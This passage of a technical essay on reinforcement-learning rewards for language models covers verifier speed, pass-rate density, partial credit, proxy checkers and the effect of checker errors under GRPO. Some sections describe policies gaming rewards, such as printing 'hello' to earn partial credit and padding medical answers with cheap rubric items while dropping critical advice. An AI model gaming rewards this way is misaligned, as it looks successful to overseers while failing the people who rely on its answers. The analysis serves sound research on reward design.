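where π(x) is the probability of choosing that type and Δt_x is its running time. Suppose a policy picks a 10-second solution and a 100-second solution equally often. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 50 verdicts on the fast one and 5 on the slow one. Even if the slow solution has an advantage of +1.5 and the fast one only +0.5, the fast one gets more total reinforcement (25 against 7.5). Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the running time, which cancels the bias and puts the slow solution ahead by three to one.

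The formula applies when a fixed share of machines works on each kind of solution. If each machine instead starts a new attempt whenever it finishes one, then over a long period it completes fast and slow attempts in the same proportions that the policy picks them. The bias then comes from time limits, which cut off slow programs, and from fast verdicts arriving first, which moves the policy toward the fast solution before the first slow verdict arrives. In both setups, the model learns to prefer fast solutions even though the reward doesn't include speed.

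### Feedback from users, robots and laboratories

Some verdicts have to come from outside the computer. Cursor, a coding-tool company, trains its model Composer on how real users react to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects reactions, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the data come from the version being trained. At that rate, 1,000 cycles would still take about seven months.

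Cursor makes up for having few cycles by using billions of tokens of user interactions in each one. The reward is noisy, and the team says it needs large batches to make progress. In one comparison among live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Users currently respond within an hour of an edit. The team expects this wait to grow as agents take on longer jobs, but it also expects clearer feedback, because users will be judging a finished result.

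A robot has to carry out each attempt in real time. At one minute each, the 5.3 million attempts that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take a single robot ten years, so robot training has to use far fewer. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reviews several methods. One reached near-perfect success on individual tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours, with people stepping in to guide the robot, but the result didn't generalize well even within a task. Another needed an average of 12.1 hours of robot time per task. A third succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks but needed over 1,000 real attempts at each.

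Laboratory experiments are slower still. Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories to train scientific AI models, says in a job posting that experiments take "days or weeks, not milliseconds." In an interview summarized in Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, the company's technology chief, Andy Beam, said it prefers fast successive rounds of experiments to large, noisy screens that test many things at once. This approach favors low latency over throughput. A large screen returns more results, but the model can't use any of them to choose the next experiment until the screen is over.

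Engineering can sometimes shorten the experiment. Lila's materials team rebuilt a test of how much gas a material takes up, making it roughly 2,500 times faster. At that speed, a day-long test would take about 35 seconds. Biological processes are harder to speed up. Beam said that nobody can make the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, go faster.

### Fast stand-ins for slow outcomes

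When the true outcome takes too long to observe, a developer can train on a faster measure that correlates with it. Researchers testing diets, for example, might measure cholesterol after six weeks instead of waiting years to see who develops heart disease. But at six weeks per update, 1,000 sequential updates would take 115 years, so training needs much faster proxies than medicine does.

Shrinking the task can make the real check fast. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the delay in machine learning engineering came from the size of the dataset. Cutting down existing datasets would have invalidated their test sets and leaderboard scores, so the team had AI agents invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. In each task, a hidden rule plus some random noise produces the correct labels. In a road-damage task, for instance, the rule might set the severity from the share of pixels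 that lie on an edge.

Average execution time fell from nearly 200 seconds to under 15, which was fast enough to train synchronously. On a benchmark of real Kaggle competitions, the resulting models won medals 20% to 67% more often, in relative terms, than models that had learned by imitating examples. This is evidence against the view of Erdil and colleagues, who expect automatically generated tasks to give weaker training. However, the small tasks don't expose problems that only matter at scale, such as a program that works on 200 rows but would run out of memory on a million.

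Another approach is to predict the outcome. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model proposes ways to improve the training of other models. Testing a proposal properly requires a training run, so a second model instead reads the records of past experiments and predicts how much the proposal would help. Each prediction takes one call to a language model. A proposal that repeats an earlier success gets a high predicted gain but teaches the researchers nothing, so the reward ranks repeats below every valid new proposal.

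The slow version of this check is possible with enough computing. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the training software ran the experiments that a model proposed, with 128 or 256 proposals in each group. The average result improved but the best result didn't. Because the software ran the experiments themselves, a stand-in for the real check can't explain why the best result failed to improve.

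Biologists have an especially strong reason to predict results rather than measure them, because adding computers doesn't speed up laboratory work. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about cells, such as whether two genes are likely to be active together. Models trained on experimental data scored the answers in place of new experiments. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, the developer's own account, acknowledges that such approximate scores could produce an inaccurate model. The trained model did better than several ordinary language models, which suggests the scores were useful overall but doesn't show which of the scoring models' mistakes it picked up.

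A developer can also reuse old measurements. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* uses existing measurements of protein stability to train a model that designs proteins. Training doesn't have to wait for new lab results, but the measured proteins aren't ones the model designed. Because the records aren't updated during training, the model gets no feedback from the lab if it starts to design proteins unlike any in them. A review, *Steering generative models for protein design*, describes a related project that trained for brighter fluorescent proteins while limiting how far the model could drift from its starting point.

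In robotics, stand-ins save labor more clearly than time. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a robot's policy inside a model that generates video of what the robot would see. A typical run of 20 to 40 updates takes 25 to 35 hours, or about an hour per update. The whole run takes longer than the 12.1 hours of real robot time in the study above, though the tasks differ. But nobody has to supervise the robot or put the cup back on the table after each attempt. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a similar video model, with a second model to judge whether the simulated attempt succeeded. The resulting policy did up to twice as well on a real robot as one trained in a conventional software simulator.

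Zeng and colleagues built a stand-in that is slower than the check it replaces. Their verifier, Dockerless, judges a bug fix without running any tests. It works out a few questions from the bug report and a known correct fix, sends out agents to search the code for answers, and then gives a score. This took longer than running the tests, but it still made up only 7.2% of the time per rollout, and it removed the fixed cost of setting up a test environment for each new repository. (Some of that cost had come earlier, since the verifier learned from 3,700 issues for which tests already existed.)

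A model trained with scores from Dockerless solved 62.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, while one trained with real tests solved 62.4%. The starting model already solved 60.6%, so training with Dockerless added 1.4 points and training with tests added 1.8. On a benchmark covering several programming languages, training with Dockerless added 2.3 points and training with tests added 3.6. On a harder benchmark, the Dockerless model lost 0.1 points and the model trained with tests gained 0.4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the checker, because the model trained with tests could also run code in the full environment during its attempts.

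All these stand-ins can also miss part of the goal, and they may miss more of it as the policy's attempts become less like those on which the stand-in was accurate. The developer can detect this by running the slow check on a small sample of recent attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 gets the $100 expert review from the start of this section, the 3.2 million attempts need 3,200 reviews, which cost $320,000 instead of $320 million. Each review can take a week without delaying updates, although its results will then apply to a week-old policy.

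## Reward density: how much each score tells the learner

A verdict that is correct, fast and takes little compute can still teach the model almost nothing. If the model fails a task every time, another failure adds no information, and neither does another success on a task it always solves.

Binary entropy puts a number on this. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in one pass-or-fail verdict, in bits, is

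H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict carries the most information, 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 2%, it carries an average of 0.14 bits. A success then provides 5.6 bits but occurs only about once in 50 attempts, and each failure provides only about 0.03 bits.

The variance of the score, p(1 − p), also peaks at one half, where it is 0.25. At 2% it is about 0.02. Variance matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If the checker accepts a share p of a group of G rollouts, the sizes of their advantages, ignoring the signs, add up to

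2G · √(p(1 − p))

In GRPO, the absolute advantages in a group of eight attempts sum to 8 when four succeed and 5.3 when one succeeds. The single success has a large advantage of +2.65, but the group as a whole has less effect on the update than an evenly split one. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) proves the same relation for a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.

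If all the scores in a group are equal, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid for the attempts and the checks and gets no update. The chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^8 = 15% with 8 rollouts and 1 − 0.98^64 = 73% with 64. (A group in which everything succeeds is too unlikely to matter here.)

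| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Variance | Mixed results in a group of 8 | Mixed results in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 94% | over 99% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |

Groups with equal scores are common. Koyluoglu had a small untrained model answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each, and on 51.4% of them it got all eight answers right or all eight wrong. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same share, 51.3%, during a mathematics training run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models did worse at checkpoints where more problems had only failed attempts, though a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

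Verdicts look even sparser compared with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) of existing text. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token can provide up to 16 bits early in pretraining and a few bits later. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score. One bit spread over 100,000 tokens is 0.00001 bits per token. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because many of the bits in pretraining concern things like a writer's choice of synonym, while the checker's one bit is about whether the model did the job.

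### Pass-rate targets

Builders told Barber and Denain that a task needs a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, which fits this arithmetic. If the policy solves a task once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 64 rollouts has a 64% chance of containing a success, but a group of 8 has only a 12% chance. The lowest usable pass rate therefore depends on how many rollouts the developer can run for each task.

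One person's suggestion to retire a task near a 70% pass rate is harder to derive. A verdict at 70% still carries 0.88 bits. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO with a perfect checker, the pass rate rises fastest at 50%. It rises about 77% as fast at 70%, and only about 2% as fast at 2%. If only information mattered, a developer who accepted tasks at 2% would keep them until 98%. The better argument for retiring a task at 70% is that it has at most 30 points left to gain, and the same rollouts might achieve more on a task at 20%.

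A measured pass rate is also only an estimate. A model with a true pass rate of 2% on a task will fail all eight of eight attempts 85% of the time, so a developer who discards every task with no successes will lose some usable ones. But a task that nobody has solved may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate needs a second annotator to solve it without seeing the answer.

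### Solutions the policy never samples

GRPO makes sampled rollouts more or less likely, so it can't reinforce a solution that is never sampled. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. In their model, a kind of solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero however long training lasts.

Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice whether the policy ever produces a correct answer depends on the number of attempts. Suppose it would write a correct proof of a theorem once in a billion tries. If DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts on that theorem, the chance of getting even one correct proof would have been about 0.5%.

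Training on other tasks can enable a model to solve a problem it previously failed on every attempt. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from equal scores to mixed ones during training. A developer can also supply a correct solution directly. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which describes a set of models for operations research, tests replacing one failed response in an all-wrong group with a verified solution to the same problem. The other seven responses then score lower than the replacement, but someone must already have solved the problem.

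For groups where every attempt was wrong, the same team also tried comparing the scores with a fixed baseline of 0.1 instead of the group's mean, so that every failure gets a negative advantage. This discourages the policy from repeating those attempts but doesn't show it what to do instead.

### Averaging many verdicts

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei suggests averaging scores across problems, which gives a smooth benchmark score but doesn't rank attempts at a single problem. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score, whatever happens on the other problems. Averaging over the eight attempts doesn't help either, because GRPO subtracts that average from each score. A large batch makes it more likely that some groups have mixed results, though. With 32 problems at a 2% pass rate and 16 attempts each, about 9 groups will contain a success, and the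 other 23 will provide no training signal.

Wei's suggestion works for a single problem when each attempt can be tested on many examples. For example, programs that sort photographs can be ranked by the share of 1,000 photographs each one labels correctly.

### Partial credit

Many tasks can be split into parts that are checked separately. Counting how many of ten tests pass gives eleven possible scores instead of two, so a score can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

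*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a model to follow instructions. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and another answered the questions about each response. Suppose the user wants three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel." A response that meets the first two requirements but uses "travel" scores 2/3. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, training raised the model's score from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the exact rule-based checks instead of a language-model judge reached 88.9%.

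Density may not explain much of this gain. Dash and colleagues also trained on a single yes-or-no verdict about the whole response. With a smaller judge, training on the checklist scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for the single verdict, but with a larger judge it scored 85.0%, compared with 85.6%. They argue that averaging several answers cancels some of a weak judge's mistakes, which matters less when the judge is strong.

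The method needs one judge call per question. Most checklists had five to eight questions, so a group of eight responses takes 40 to 64 calls instead of 8. The method also depends on good checklists. With the smaller judge and a shorter training run, checklists written by the starting model raised the score to only 75.1%, while those written by DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 82.4%.

Programming tasks already have tests, so giving partial credit takes almost no extra work. Even so, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed didn't reliably beat rewarding only programs that passed them all. The scores were denser, but the updates didn't consistently move the policy toward full solutions, and updates from different partial solutions sometimes moved it in opposite directions.

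Partial credit can penalize a nearly correct program. Suppose a task has ten tests, and two of them use inputs so large that only a fast algorithm finishes in time. Seven of eight rollouts use a slow algorithm and pass eight tests each. The eighth uses the fast algorithm but prints its answers in the wrong format, so it fails all ten. The slow programs get an advantage of +0.38 each, and the fast one gets −2.65. The update therefore pushes hardest against the program that needs only a one-line fix. If only a full pass counted, all eight would score zero and there would be no update, which would be better.

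*Beyond Binary* (2026) attributes part of the problem to counting every test equally, since tests differ in difficulty and a suite may contain many easy ones. Its method, VeRPO, weights tests differently. In the example, heavier weights on the two hard tests would reduce the slow programs' scores, but the badly formatted program would still get zero.

### Credit for attempts that accomplish nothing

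Some rewards give credit before a program passes any tests. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program gets 0.2 for being valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. The stages match common failures, such as crashing or producing no output.

Under this scheme, a program that only prints "hello" earns 0.6. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard task passes every test 10% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average score is

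0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Printing "hello" scores more than twice as much as the serious attempt, and the policy can do it every time. If the checker gave credit only for passing every test, the serious attempt would average 0.1 and "hello" would score 0.

Partial credit for printing output also stops providing a training signal once every rollout prints something and none passes a test. All of them then score 0.6, so their advantages are zero again. Learning to print is somewhat useful if the model used to print nothing, but it doesn't bring the model much closer to solving the task. Partial credit helps only if the policy is more likely to reach a full solution from the higher-scoring attempts.

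### Averaging the criteria or requiring all of them

When a task has several criteria, the developer can reward the share that an attempt meets or reward only attempts that meet every one. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared these rules by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Before training, the model fully satisfied 51.4% of the benchmark's prompts. This rose to 53.6% with rewards for the share of criteria met, 55.7% with an equal mix of the two rules, and 58.1% with rewards only for meeting every criterion.

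The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors the strict rule. The model's performance before training may have favored it too. If the training prompts were about as hard as the benchmark, the model already got full marks about half the time. A pass-or-fail score is most informative at that rate, so averaging would have had little sparsity to fix.

Under the strict rule, successes quickly become rare as the number of criteria grows or the model gets weaker. If a policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it passes a task with 5 criteria 59% of the time and a task with 20 criteria 12% of the time. At 70% per criterion, it passes the 20-criterion task less than once in 1,000 attempts. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use the strict rule for office-style tasks in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* and acknowledge that it makes rewards "exponentially sparse."

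Averaging causes problems when some criteria matter much more than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, where a judge checked each response against a list of criteria and the reward was a weighted average of the results. A reminder to drink water can add as much to such a reward as the decision to send someone to the emergency room, and is far easier to produce. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the response gets the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

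The incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before any training. Editing the untrained model's answers to name an extra item in this way raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

They then sorted the criteria into two to five groups per prompt and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The physicians' score ended at 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. Putting all the criteria into a single group did about as well on the physicians' score (36.9) but reached only 33.5 on the ordinary one. With a single group, all eight responses in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time, so most of the computing produced no update. None of these versions got back to the untrained model's 54.1.

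*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a response zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the criteria. Extra material can't make up for a missing diagnosis, but the reward can still rank two responses that both include the diagnosis. If no response in a group meets the essential criteria, all the responses tie at zero, so the policy has to meet those criteria at least occasionally.

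### Signals from the middle of an attempt

A developer can score the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Suppose eight attempts to fix a bug all fail, but three find the faulty file and five edit the wrong one. The final scores are equal, but step scores can still favor finding the right file. When the final results tie, *TRCA* (2026), a method for agents that take many steps, sets their contribution to zero, so that only the step scores distinguish the attempts.

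Step scores also address the problem that GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage. But judging each step takes more work than judging the result once. It's also often unclear whether a step was good until the attempt is over, and a policy can learn to produce steps that score well but don't help solve the task. The DeepSeek-R1 paper discusses the difficulty of making step scores work.

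Zhu and colleagues get information about the middle of an attempt without a step scorer. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, their software replays the first part of a successful one and lets the policy continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the first part of a failed one, so the policy has to recover from a mistake. Only the new part of each attempt counts in the update. The software adjusts the length of the replayed part to keep the pass rate near 50%.

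In a mathematics run, this raised the average pass rate of tasks with one success in eight to 48.5% and lowered that of tasks with seven in eight to 51.5%. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score after 66 hours of training instead of 133. A 32-billion-parameter model roughly matched the ordinary method's best score after 173 hours instead of 268.

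The method needs an environment that behaves the same way when the software replays an attempt. It also needs at least one success to replay, so tasks with no successes in eight attempts still give the learner nothing to learn from.

### Written feedback as a training signal

Even a strict checker usually produces more information about a failed attempt than a score of zero, but GRPO uses only the score. A failed test can show the expected and actual output, and under Tian and colleagues' rule the checker records which criterion an attempt missed.

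One way to use the text is on-policy self-distillation. The policy writes an attempt, and a copy of the same model that can also read the feedback computes its own probability for each word of that attempt. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward the copy's. If the feedback is that a program crashes on an empty list, the copy should give a higher probability to a line that checks for one. The policy gets a signal for every word, even if all eight attempts failed.

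*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a related method in which the copy reads the list of criteria rather than comments on the attempt. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.0 to 37.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of criteria raised the averages to 45.6 and 50.4. The researchers attribute the poor result to the self-distillation runs' smaller budget for generating text. The comparison therefore can't settle whether written feedback works, but it shows that a signal on every word doesn't guarantee improvement.

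Having a person or a strong model write comments on each attempt also costs more than running a test suite. The copy has to be able to use the comments, too. If the model can't solve the problem even with the feedback, the copy's probabilities aren't worth imitating.

### Choosing tasks by difficulty

The last option keeps the checker unchanged and changes which tasks the policy attempts. A common method, DAPO, generates attempts first, discards the groups with equal scores, and generates more until the batch is full. Every update then uses only groups with differing scores, but generating the discarded ones still takes compute.

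Koyluoglu tries to predict which problems will give mixed results before the model attempts them in training. The untrained model first answers every problem eight times, and the software sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers, from zero to eight. During training, the software keeps a running estimate of how much the scores in each bin vary. It draws most problems from the bins with the highest estimates and occasionally tries the others again, since the model may have improved enough to solve some of them.

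The untrained model scored 37.5% on held-out mathematics problems. Training on randomly chosen problems raised this to 41.6% at best. Choosing problems by predicted variation raised it to 42.9%, so the gain from training was about 32% larger. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Choosing problems once, before training, gave half to two thirds of the improvement over random choice.

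The method generates no extra rollouts during training, but sorting the problems beforehand takes about 304,000 answers, while the largest training runs used only 32,000. A developer would need to reuse the sorted problems over many runs from the same starting model, as Koyluoglu did, before the savings made up for the sorting.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports trying a version that doesn't require sorting problems beforehand. If the policy got every answer right the last time it saw a problem, the software gave that problem two rollouts instead of eight and used the other six on other problems. However, the software can't identify an easy problem until the policy has completed a full group of eight rollouts on it.

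Better selection mostly made Koyluoglu's model more consistent. The share of held-out problems that it solved in all 16 attempts rose by 0.89 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from problems of medium difficulty.

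## Noise: how often the checker is wrong

A 50% pass rate makes verdicts as informative as they can be, provided the verdicts are right. Real checkers get some of them wrong.

Some errors are random, like those of the flaky checker on the faulty machine, and depend only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. A wrong answer key causes an error that returns every time the policy tries the task. (Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are a separate problem.)

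### How random errors slow learning

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Let p be the probability that an attempt is wrong, so the true pass rate is 1 − p. Let FP and FN be the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. A right attempt then gets an average score of 1 − FN, and a wrong attempt gets an average score of FP. The difference between these averages is Youden's index:

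J = 1 − FN − FP

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The checker accepts a share q of all attempts, where

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p · FP

so the standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). On average, the advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong attempt by

J / σ(p)

This gap determines how the policy changes. In the simplest version of the mathematical model, p changes at the rate

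dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, p falls and the policy improves. If J is 0, p drifts with no trend. If J is below 0, the checker accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and both error rates are 25%, so J is 0.5. The checker accepts half of all attempts, which gives an accepted attempt an advantage of +1 and a rejected one −1. A right attempt gets +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.5. A wrong attempt averages −0.5. With a perfect checker the averages would be +1 and −1, so the gap is half as wide and the policy learns at half speed. (Rad and colleagues print the ratio of the two speeds upside down in one equation, but they correctly conclude that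 a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.)

The slowdown is larger on harder and easier tasks. Dividing the noisy speed by the speed with a perfect checker gives

J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

Checker errors weaken GRPO's training signal more when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a checker passes 25% of wrong attempts and fails 25% of correct ones. The gap in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts is then 50% of what a perfect checker would give when half of the attempts are wrong, 33% when nine in ten are wrong, and 16% when 98 in 100 are wrong. On a very hard task, nearly all the true scores are zero, so they vary little. Random errors make the scores vary more, which shrinks the gap because GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

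The same thing happens as the policy masters a task. According to the formula, getting from 50% right to 90% right takes about 2.4 times as many updates as with a perfect checker, and getting from 50% to 99% takes about 4.9 times as many. Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate" because p eventually reaches zero with any J above 0, though the last few points can take a very long time.

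Which kind of error slows learning more also depends on the stage of training. Suppose J is 0.5 and 98% of attempts are wrong. If all the errors are false negatives, the policy learns at 70% of full speed. If they are all false positives, it learns at 14%, because wrongly accepted attempts far outnumber right ones. On a task that the policy gets right 98% of the time, these figures are reversed.

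### Error rates of real checkers

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several mathematics checkers. The table lists these rates alongside the speed the formula gives if the errors are random, as a share of the speed with a perfect checker.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Speed at 50% pass rate | Speed at 10% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 90% | 94% |
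| Language model as verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 63% | 65% |

The first two rows come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the third from other test sets. The reward model rejects far more correct answers than the language model does, but on hard problems it would train a policy about twice as fast. Real errors aren't purely random, so the speeds are only a rough guide.

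False negatives can look more common than they are. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a mathematics dataset in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right, according to Gupta and Joshi. That figure is a share of the rejections, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If a policy gets 800 of 1,000 problems right, and the checker rejects 15% of those right answers and all 200 wrong ones, then 120 of its 320 rejections, or 37.5%, are mistakes. In *TinyV*, having a small model recheck the rejections raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

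### A test of the theory on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against a test suite, treated the result as correct, and then flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

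| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicted, the direction of learning changed around J = 0. The model barely improved when J was 0 and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when J was just below 0.

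The two runs at a J of 0.3 show how the effects of false negatives and false positives differ. At a 12.8% pass rate, the formula gives 52% of full speed with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. The measured gains were 40% and 23%, respectively, of the gain with a perfect checker. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula describes one task and the experiment averaged over many.

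Rad and colleagues link this result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis favors the other checker, because it predicts that the share of wrong attempts eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. The early-training formula is more relevant because the models in these two runs still failed over 80% of the validation problems.

The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't establish that noisy and clean training end in the same place. Rad and colleagues take no position on what would have happened with more training.

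Their own equations predict a lasting difference when training includes a KL penalty. Training settles where the penalty's pull toward the reference copy balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens only the push, so the policy settles closer to where it began. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting success rate is strictly lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. In its experiments, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and noise level. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs also lacked clipping. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

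### Correcting scores when the error rates are known

If a developer knows the checker's error rates, the training software can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

The backward correction changes the score so that its average is right:

corrected score = (score − FP) / J

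If both error rates are 25%, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection. A right attempt then earns 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, the same as with a perfect checker.

However, the individual scores vary more, especially as J shrinks. If both error rates are 45%, an acceptance scores 5.5 and a rejection scores −4.5, so the policy needs many attempts before the errors average out. The software has to apply the correction after GRPO normalizes the scores, because normalizing would otherwise undo it.

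The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It can weight an accepted attempt by +FN and a rejected one by −(1 − FN). With both error rates at 25%, these weights are +0.25 and −0.75. A right attempt then averages 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.75 = −0.5. On average, the update leaves right attempts alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which moves probability to the right ones. The false-positive rate changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

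The false-negative rate still has to be estimated. Cai and colleagues do this during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejections, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models from labeled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

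A correction can't recover the information the errors destroyed. If the error rates are the same on every task, dividing by J has much the same effect as taking larger steps. The correction should help more when there is a KL penalty, because it restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty.

A rough estimate of the error rates may not be good enough either. If both rates are 25% and someone grades 100 right and 100 wrong attempts by hand, the estimate of J has a margin of error of about 0.12. That margin matters little when J is 0.5, but a lot when J is 0.1.

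### Errors that affect a whole group

Two checkers can have the same error rates but spread their errors differently among the attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye studied this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for submitting no code block. The results of 16 attempts at a problem form a grid with one row per attempt and one column per test.

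The experiments flipped the results in single cells of this grid, in whole rows (every test for one attempt), in whole columns (one test for every attempt), or in the entire grid. Each of these four methods flipped an average of 10% of the results and drew new random flips each time training returned to a problem. The table gives the best validation reward for two open models.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
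|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The entire grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for every attempt | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors on single attempts. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern held for both models.

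Flipping an entire group does surprisingly little harm because it exactly reverses the advantages. If a right attempt would have gotten +1.73, it gets −1.73. With a probability f of flipping the group, the expected advantages are

(1 − f) · A + f · (−A) = (1 − 2f) · A

If the checker flips 10% of its verdicts, training takes nine steps in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction, which leaves 80% of the progress it would make with no flips. The same calculation predicts that learning stops when 50% of verdicts are flipped.

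Flipping each attempt's verdict separately damages many more groups than flipping whole groups at once. With pass-or-fail scores and eight attempts per group, a 10% flip rate changes at least one verdict in 57% of groups. Separate flips also weaken the signal more. If one attempt in eight is right, they reduce the expected gap between right and wrong attempts to about 66% of its clean value, compared with 80% for whole-group flips.

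The difference is especially clear when every attempt fails. Flipping all the verdicts in the group produces no update because every attempt still gets the same score, but flipping just one gives a wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65. Such mistakes may cancel out over many updates, but until then they move the policy for no reason.

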